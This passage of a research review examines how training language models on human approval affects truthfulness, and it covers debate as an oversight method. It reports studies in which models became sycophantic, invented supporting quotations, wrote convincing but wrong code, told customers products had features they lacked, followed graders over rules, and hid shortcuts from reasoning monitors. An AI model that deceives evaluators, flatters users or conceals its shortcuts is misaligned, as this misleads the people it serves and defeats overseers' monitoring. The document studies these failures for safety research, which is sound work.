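Suppose the reward in the example is the approval rate. Convincing errors start out one eleventh as common as right answers, and training multiplies that ratio by $e^{0.15\beta}$ because their approval rates differ by 0.15. At β = 5, the model is right 80% of the time, which is close to its peak accuracy. At β = 16, it produces right answers and convincing errors about equally often. At β = 40, it is right less than 3% of the time, but people approve 95% of its answers.

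Both methods therefore improve the model at first by suppressing clumsy errors, then make it worse by promoting convincing ones. Gans (2026) uses the same exponential formula in an economic analysis, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, and finds that RLHF raises quality when the learned reward matches quality, but can amplify any mismatch between the two.

### How a preference for agreement grows

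Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exponential formula to work out when training increases it. Suppose a user says something false, and the original model agrees with probability *p* and otherwise corrects the user. Training changes the probability of agreement by

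$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where *m*₁ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing replies and *m*₀ is its average over corrections. Agreement becomes more common exactly when *m*₁ is larger. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs has a *p* near zero, so training has little to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the preference data. Take every pair of one agreeing reply and one correction, and let *P* be the share of people who prefer the agreeing reply. The average log-odds across these pairs is

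$$B = \text{average of } \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If the reward model fits people's choices exactly and *B* is positive, agreeing replies get a higher average reward. Weak optimisation for that reward then makes the trained model more sycophantic.

Training can make a model agree less even when people prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose the model can correct the user in one way or agree in ten equally likely ways. People prefer each of nine agreeing replies to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is absurd and they prefer it only 1% of the time. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet *B* is slightly negative (−0.09) because the strong preference against the absurd reply outweighs the weak preferences for the other nine. Very weak training would therefore make this model agree less.

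By my calculation, that protection disappears once β passes about 0.1, and at β = 1 the odds of agreement are 35% higher than before training. The training suppresses the absurd reply and promotes the other nine. Shapira and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can reverse the effect in this way, so a developer who checks only *B* could miss the problem.

They also tested the theory by adding a user's mistaken belief to questions. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n made replies more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the scores came from reward models, the test does not establish how much of the bias came from people.

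People might prefer replies that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this preference is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, but they have not tested this. The belief bias experiments make their suspicion plausible, since people accept arguments more readily when they already believe the conclusion.

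### When the reward model is wrong and when people are

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimisation is the version of this in which further training raises the reward but lowers the quality the reward was meant to measure. It can happen because the reward model mispredicts what people would approve, or because people approve things that are wrong. I will call these the prediction gap and the judgement gap.

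The best-known measurements concern the prediction gap. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford enough human labels, so they let a large reward model play the part of people. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised against the smaller ones, and tracked the large model's score. That score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed

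$$R(d) = d\,(a - bd)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, and going twice that far cancels the whole gain. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it at up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a logarithm in the formula.

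Random mistakes alone would not make quality fall. Gao and colleagues consider a reward equal to true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves. If the two vary equally, each extra point of reward brings half a point of quality on average, so average quality keeps rising with reward. For quality to fall, errors must become more common among the highest-scoring outputs, as convincing errors do.

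Later studies found overoptimisation in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rises and then falls as n increases in ordinary best-of-n sampling.

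More labels reduce the prediction gap, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that under a simple model of the problem, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Beyond a certain point, allowing more divergence without collecting more comparisons therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that 500-fold range, the square root of log *M* grows by only 40%. This formula fitted the results well, although plain log *M* fitted nearly as well in some tests. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, so the experiments, like those of 2022, leave out people's own mistakes.

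Fresh labels on the optimised model's outputs are more useful than extra labels on old outputs, because they cover the places where the reward model has started to go wrong. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which retraining the reward model on fresh labels helped less with each round.

None of this closes the judgement gap. My best-of-n example has no prediction gap, because it uses exact approval rates. Another million labels from the same readers would confirm that they approve convincing errors 95% of the time. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

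Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that if people see only part of what an AI does, RLHF rewards the behaviour that looks best to them, even with unlimited comparisons. In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and a person judges it from the log. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If the person is not suspicious enough, training teaches the agent to hide its failures.

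The opposite mistake also has a cost. In another example, the log says nothing when an installation succeeds, and a suspicious person assumes that the agent skipped it. Training then teaches the agent to produce long logs that the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF's favoured behaviour differs from the truly best one, it must involve making results look better than they are, paying a price to avoid looking worse, or both. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person.)

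These people are otherwise close to ideal judges, since their choices follow sensibly from their beliefs. A reader who sees only a written chain of reasoning is in a similar position if they cannot check what its premises describe. Developers could try to correct for what readers cannot see, but Lang and colleagues show that the comparisons sometimes lack the information needed to do this, even if the developer knows exactly what readers believe.

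Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one AI judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts drawn at random from eight judges. On GPQA, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than the single judge, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose by 1 to 5 percentage points. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. The majority accepted slightly more wrong answers than the single judge (53% against 51%), and the accuracy of the chosen answers barely changed. The same limit applies to human graders who miss the same errors.

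### When the argument fails

The argument holds only if the model can produce convincing errors. Without them, a right answer in the example would win whenever the draw contained one, and correctness would approach 100%. The example also assumes that convincing errors are equally common on every question. If they occurred on only one question in five, and made up a quarter of the outputs there, they would still be 5% of outputs overall. But selection could lower correctness only on those questions, so overall correctness would settle near 80%.

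Better models may still produce convincing errors. Iyengar compared 17 models on a programming benchmark and found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. The tests were automatic, so this result shows only that a fixed check can catch a smaller share of wrong programs as models improve.

Weak optimisation is also safe in the example, where choosing the best of three or four outputs helps a great deal. But approval is still rising when correctness starts to fall, so the developer needs some other measure of correctness, at least on a sample of questions, to know when to stop. Correctness does not always rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this pattern as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, but Wahi points out that its analysis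 also allows steady improvement or an immediate decline. Correctness falls immediately in one of Wahi's own examples, where the highest-scoring output is a bad one that the model already produces half the time.

The argument also fails if readers never approve an error more often than a right answer to the same question, even if they are bad at rejecting errors. If readers in the example approved convincing errors 79% of the time instead of 95%, right answers would rank first and would win with probability 1 − 0.45ⁿ, which is 96% at *n* = 4 and almost 100% at *n* = 16. A scorer that overrates every output by the same amount is also harmless, because it doesn't change their ranking.

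Readers do not always meet this condition. People who saw only the answers of the fictional AI Theta agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, but selecting for approval has a similar effect. A system that searches for approval will find the cases where a wrong answer is more appealing than the right one.

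## What has training on approval done to real models?

In the best-known test with human readers, training a model for approval made its wrong answers more convincing without making it better at the task. Wen and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on models with 7 billion parameters, which were small even then. A later review of their code found serious faults in the training. Studies since then have found related changes in other models, but they measured what the models wrote and didn't test how many people would believe it.

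### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, or a little under 4,000 words. For each question, the model chose between the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

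Wen and colleagues took models that had learned to imitate example arguments or reference programs and trained them further with reinforcement learning. They tried two reward models for the reading task. One learned from verdicts on answers and arguments that people gave without a time limit. The other learned from about 39,000 comparisons in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between replies from two chatbots.

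For code, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they simulated human approval by rewarding a program for passing the two easiest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The simulated reward matched an evaluator's verdict almost as well as a second evaluator's verdict did.

The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, on 250 questions per task. For the reading task they used 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on tests they wrote.

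These evaluators were probably better than average. The researchers hired 45 and 20 people for a trial round, then dropped those who blindly agreed with the model, cheated or did careless work. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had written an output.

Each evaluator rated their confidence that the output was right, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so an unsure evaluator who answered 50% counted as rejecting the output.

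### Approval without correctness

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose in all of them.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
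| Code, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing between two answers, but it includes cases where evaluators were only unsure about a correct answer.

Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise the trained model could have looked more convincing because its mistakes fell on harder questions. This restriction left only about 100 questions per task. If evaluators judged each wrong output once, the reported increases in this rate have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The true increases are therefore very unlikely to be zero, but they could be much smaller or larger than reported.

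The table also helps to show whether evaluators became readier to approve everything or worse at telling right from wrong. Approving one more wrong output adds to both approvals and errors, while approving one more right output adds an approval and removes an error. If correctness stayed the same, then out of every 100 outputs

$$\text{extra wrong outputs approved} = \frac{a+e}{2}, \qquad \text{extra right outputs approved} = \frac{a-e}{2}$$

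where *a* is the rise in approval and *e* is the rise in the error rate. For code, evaluators approved about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and no more right ones. With the Chatbot Arena reward they approved 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one, and with the other reading reward, 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones. Almost none of the extra approval went to right outputs, so the evaluators had become worse at telling the two apart. A lower threshold alone, which explains most belief bias, would have raised approval of right outputs too.

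Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading set-ups and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. With so few programmers, though, the statistical evidence for code is borderline (p = 0.049). Evaluators also kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them.

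Evaluators were also more confident in their mistakes after the model was trained on approval. They more often marked a wrong answer to a reading question as right with 100% confidence. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know how easy it is to miss a bug.

### How wrong answers became convincing

One reading question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were "robots" or "an alien race". The original model and the trained model both wrongly chose the aliens and supported their answer with selected lines from the story. The evaluator who saw the original model's argument noticed that the lines did not rule out robots. The evaluator who saw the trained model's argument wrote that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct".

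The trained model was also better at inventing evidence. When asked what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do, it wrongly answered that publishers would gain money. It supported this with a long quotation saying that open access would add billions of dollars a year to national economies. Wen and colleagues class the quotation as fabricated. An evaluator replied, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." But even if the figures were real, a gain to national economies would not show that publishers gain money.

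The original model's arguments often had obvious flaws. In one case it defended answer A in detail and then gave reasons for answer B, and the evaluator noticed. After training, the model argued for one answer throughout. People were less likely to accept the fictional AI Theta's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so training seems to have removed one of the few signs of error that readers notice. In other cases, the trained model replaced an obvious confusion of cause and effect with a subtler one.

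In the programming task, evaluators wrote three to five tests for each program. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. This happened even when the trained program was worse. On one problem, the trained program passed 32.6% of the official tests and the original passed 58.1%. The original was clear enough for an evaluator to see that it had missed a condition. The trained program was too convoluted for the evaluator to follow, so they wrote three tests, and it passed them all.

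Wrong programs in general became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first. In a problem about a cinema clerk giving change, the original model's program checked the banknotes of the two previous customers even for the first person in the queue, and the evaluator caught the mistake. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious mistake and passed five tests.

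Wen and colleagues also tried to detect these errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code when its prompt contained a trigger, but it did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that became convincing as an unintended result of training.

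### The run rewarded for right answers

To check whether any reinforcement learning would have made the models more persuasive, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before.

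In the reading task, the reward depended only on the model's choice of answer, so training did not improve its arguments, which were generally unconvincing. Evaluators tended to choose "unsure", which counted as rejection. A developer who judged this run by approval would have seen little improvement, or even a decline, although the model had become better at the task. In the programming task, which involved no separate argument, evaluators became more confident and their confidence was better justified.

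The control run shows that the training method could improve correctness when the reward was based on it. It also suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong outputs more convincing. But in the reading task, the rewards differed in more than accuracy, because the approval rewards scored both the answer and the argument, while the correctness reward scored only the answer. A fuller test would have added a reward for correct answers with sound arguments.

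### Does the result hold up?

The three-minute time limit may have enlarged the increase, since an invented quotation works best on someone who has no time to look for it. The passages would take about a quarter of an hour to read at ordinary speed, so people could only skim them or search for key lines, and had to rely on the argument for the rest. But the same limit applied to both versions of the model, so it cannot explain the whole increase. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or test more expert evaluators.

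The simulated reward for code is a weaker stand-in for RLHF than a reward learned from people. It is a fixed check of two easy tests, so it is likely to encourage programs that pass easy tests and nothing else. But the model's wrong programs also passed tests that the evaluators wrote themselves, which the model had not seen in training. This is presumably because people's tests resemble the easy ones. The result supports the claim that a model that learns to exploit a proxy can also mislead people, provided the proxy has the same weakness as the people.

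Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more damaging objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. Their paper includes a reply from the original researchers.

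One of the problems concerns what the reward model saw. In the reading task, as Chandna and colleagues point out, the reward model trained on people's verdicts received the question and the answers but not the passage. Wen and colleagues' own list of training inputs does not include the passage for the answering model either. A reward model in this position cannot tell a real quotation from an invented one, so it can only reward whichever sounds better. A model that has not read the story, in turn, has little to offer except invention. (Some trained answers do seem to quote the story, perhaps because the model remembered it from its original training.)

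This weakens the study as evidence about RLHF as companies practise it, since they would normally give a reward model the document that an answer is about. The control run slightly reduces this concern, because correctness rose when it was rewarded, so the model had some room to improve.

The correction does not settle the matter, because Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the experiments with people. They checked whether the reward rose without a rise in quality. This is a reasonable first check, since training is unlikely to teach a model to mislead people if the model cannot exploit its reward model. In a version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they call the underlying risk plausible, especially for future models, but think the reported effects are probably greatly overstated.

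Wen and colleagues' results are best read as showing what happens when rewards are assigned without a way to check the evidence. Lang and colleagues predicted much the same for people who see only part of what an AI does. Developers would face this situation whenever they train on the approval of readers who cannot verify the premises of a chain of reasoning. The increases of 18 to 24 points are a poor guide to how large the effect would be elsewhere.

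It isn't clear whether the effect would be stronger or weaker in today's models. They are right far more often, which leaves fewer wrong answers to defend, but they also write better arguments.

### A shop assistant that stops tracking the truth

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues measured the effect of RLHF on honesty in a simpler setting. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth. In their main experiment, a model acts as a shopping assistant for a customer who wants a certain feature, such as 5G in a phone. The customer can see only the prices. The assistant's information about the cheapest product shows that it has the feature, shows that it lacks it, or doesn't mention the feature.

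The researchers compared the open models Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF. The RLHF-trained versions came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (2025), and had learned to maximise the user's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
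| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common. Before training, about 73% of the assistant's claims that a product had the feature matched the information it had. After training, only 39% did, so a customer would have learned much less from such a claim.

Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed by asking the question as multiple choice and measuring the probability it gave each option. RLHF changed the model's claims much more than it changed these probabilities. After training, the model often said a product had the feature while giving that answer a low probability, so it had not simply become confused about the products.

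In this experiment, a language model classified each reply as making a positive, negative or uncertain claim about the feature, and the researchers compared these claims with the information they had supplied. Using a model for this is fairly safe, since it takes little judgement to see whether a reply says that a phone has 5G.

The paper's broader results depend more on the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, which labeled looser kinds of bullshit such as empty rhetoric and paltering (saying something true in order to mislead). In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, its labels matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time. But the participants hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a standard measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When at least 80% of participants agreed, the judge matched the majority every time, so it does well on clear cases,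 but many of the others may have no right answer.

By these labels, RLHF made paltering more frequent and more harmful. Asking models to reason step by step before answering also increased paltering and empty rhetoric. This may matter to anyone who hopes written reasoning will keep a model honest, though it is one of the results whose labels people would disagree about.

Nobody measured whether customers believed the assistant. The setting also puts satisfaction in direct conflict with honesty, because the happiest customer is one who thinks the cheapest product has everything they want. The experiment shows how much a model can change when the person giving approval cannot check a claim, but gives little evidence of how often training creates such a conflict. The two models in the RLHF comparison were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

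### Agreement, fake citations and graders

There is more evidence about sycophancy in released models. Shapira and colleagues describe it as unusual among the failings of language models because it often gets worse after training on preferences, the stage meant to make a model better behaved. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in RLHF-trained models generally and traced it partly to human preferences. In a preference dataset published by Anthropic, evaluators were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising for reward models also sometimes made replies less truthful.

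In other work, models complied with illogical medical requests, in the worst case every time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main chatbot models, because the update had made it too flattering for users to rely on. These cases show that developers' checks have missed sycophancy, but they don't isolate the effect of training on approval from the effects of the rest of the models' training.

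Sharma and colleagues also tested whether sycophantic replies could fool people, but in that test they told the model to deceive. Wen and colleagues designed their study partly to fill this gap, and did not tell their models to deceive. This is one reason people have relied so heavily on their study.

Invented references can also make an answer look well supported. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study that fixed its analysis plan in advance, examined open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, the largest ten times the size of those Wen and colleagues used. It reports a mild form of reward hacking in released models that nobody had deliberately corrupted. The study looked only at what the models wrote, so it doesn't establish that they were aiming for reward.

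Researchers at OpenAI tried to measure that aim in checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of a reasoning model called o3. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents which said that automatic graders reward one style of programming and that European law requires another. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often each copy used the first style:

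$$\text{grader gap} = (\text{use when graders favour it}) - (\text{use when the law favours it})$$

The gap is positive if the model follows the graders, negative if it follows the law and zero if it ignores both. It grew during o3's reinforcement learning. The graders in this experiment were fictional programs, and a model might treat human evaluators differently. But it would be worrying to train a model on human approval if it increasingly does what it thinks its grader wants.

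### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also change how a model's reasoning looks without improving what the model does. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking in which the model gets the reward without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as a reason why Google does not penalise what its models write while reasoning.

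Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes key figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning text would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

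If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to about 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This rough calculation suggests that the fall in shortcut vocabulary greatly exaggerated the change in behaviour, even among shortcuts the model still mentioned.

In a similar run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

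The accident made the model's written reasoning a less faithful record of what the model was doing. It did not test human readers, because the penalty was automatic and nobody measured whether the reasoning persuaded anyone. Human approval of reasoning chains could put the same pressure on a model if it were the reward. Readers who marked down any chain that admitted to a shortcut would make admissions less common, but they would reduce shortcuts only if they also noticed the ones the chain left out.

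This kind of accident does not always have a visible effect. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. OpenAI made a similar mistake with several models and studied the consequences. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI's score for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research considers the evidence against serious damage moderately strong.

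The pressure on the reasoning probably differed. Letting OpenAI's graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, so the model had little to gain by changing what it wrote. Google's penalty, by contrast, targeted shortcuts directly. The models may also differ, since Cheng reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

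## Does hearing the opposing case correct human judges?

Hearing the opposing case helps people somewhat. In two recent experiments, people judged more accurately after two AI advisers argued for opposite answers, while people who heard a single adviser did not improve. But judges were still far from reliable after hearing both sides, and in another experiment persuasive wording shifted verdicts about as much as debate improves them. A careful judge may also fail on some long arguments because they contain an error that neither side can find.

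### Why an opponent might help

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on the outcome of a game. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most true and useful things, and that system wins while the other loses. The person only has to follow the argument, rather than judge the answer unaided.

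In their example about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure at every stage and still be missing a fact that matters. The exchange ends when one side believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

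This debate follows one line of argument and leaves out most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. But if both sides argue as well as possible, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the others. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a beginner who cannot evaluate a master's move can still see who wins when two masters finish the game.

They also prove a mathematical version. By hearing a debate, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Given only one answer and its supporting evidence, the same judge could settle only the smaller class NP, problems whose solutions are easy to check. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

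The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments. In their experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose which pixels to reveal. This is weak evidence about human judges, because pixels cannot mislead the way words can.

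In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge can usually ask questions before deciding. This resembles ordinary training on approval, in which a person hears one case and the system making it is rewarded for convincing them. Researchers usually assign the adviser's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time.

### The first experiments

The first tests with people found no benefit from hearing opposing arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), people who knew a long text were asked to write convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with these arguments than without them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of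 counterarguments, and judges still did about as well without any arguments.

Debate helped human judges more in later experiments. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the advisers had a text that the judge could not see. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as advisers in a similar set-up and found that debate substantially helped human judges. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive advisers in consultancy made them less accurate, because judges agreed with those advisers more often whether or not they were right.

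The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw a debate with judges who saw no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared them with judges who heard a one-sided adviser who was wrong half the time. A judge who trusts such an adviser may do worse than one who hears nothing, which would make debate look more helpful in the second study.

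### Judges with strong or mistaken beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject where people already had opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the advisers and could cite scientific sources. Judges gave a verdict before and after three rounds in which they could ask questions. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

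| Set-up | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate | Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy | Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy | Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Across both groups of judges, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate improved each group by 7 points. The paper says that debate helped mainstream judges most because they finished 15 points ahead of mainstream judges in consultancy, but that gap was larger because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate.

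In the session counts for consultancy, judges ended up agreeing with the adviser 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 63% of the time when the adviser was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.7, close to the modest level in the studies of syllogisms. Part of the problem was that judges tended to agree whether or not the adviser was right. This tendency cannot help either side in a debate, because agreeing with one adviser means disagreeing with the other. But it explains less than half of the gap in accuracy between consultancy and debate. Without it, judges with the same d′ would have been right about 63% of the time, still 7 points below debate.

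Debate also made judges' confidence more informative, but not by enough to rely on. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard advice from only one side, and 0.231 after debate. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so judges did worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate.

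In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects few people know about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They designed the questions so that about half of the participants would start with a mistaken general belief. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a statement about how the United States regulated them. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers, and each of the 507 participants did only one session.

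| Group | Right before | Right after hearing the advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, then a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The 16-point rise in the debate group is the paper's main result and is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it is probably an overestimate of debate's effect. Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after, so the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would have risen by almost 9 points. A group of 92 guessers would also get 53 or more right about one time in eleven.

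The two discussion groups provide more evidence, because their members judged a debate before they discussed it. When all three groups are weighted by the sizes their percentages imply, accuracy rose 10 points, from about 48% to 59%, which is clearly better than guessing. The gain is close to the 7 points that Rahman and colleagues found with a newer model, different topics and people who judged only once.

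A fifth group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not reliably above chance, so it is unclear whether debate corrected the underlying belief or only the answer to one question.

Among people who had judged a debate, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for the 27.6% who were at least 85% confident. Someone collecting labels could keep only the confident verdicts, but this would discard most of the data, and the remaining verdicts would probably come from easier questions.

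In both experiments, judges endorsed wrong answers less often after a debate. But 30% to 40% of judges still chose the wrong answer after hearing the best case against it that a capable model could make in a few hundred words.

### An adviser who is usually right

Testing judges with an adviser who is wrong half the time shows how much more often the adviser wins the judge over with a right answer than with a wrong one. This difference matters for training, even though the even split seems unrealistic given that current models answer most questions correctly. The larger the difference, the more strongly the judge's verdict rewards being right. As in the exam study, it can be calculated from the judge's accuracy. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, it is about 20 percentage points in consultancy and 40 in debate, so an adviser would gain about twice as much from defending the truth when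 it faces an opponent.

Consultancy can be more useful than debate to a person who only wants to know whether to believe an answer. If judges responded to a consultant as they did in that study, but the consultant was right 95% of the time, they would be right 82% of the time, compared with 70% in debate. Consultancy gives higher accuracy whenever the consultant is right more than about 70% of the time. Debate looks worse on this measure because it hides which answer the model rates as more likely to be correct.

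In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people under these more realistic conditions. They told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with a version of GPT-3.5. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall, participants scored 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's first answer.

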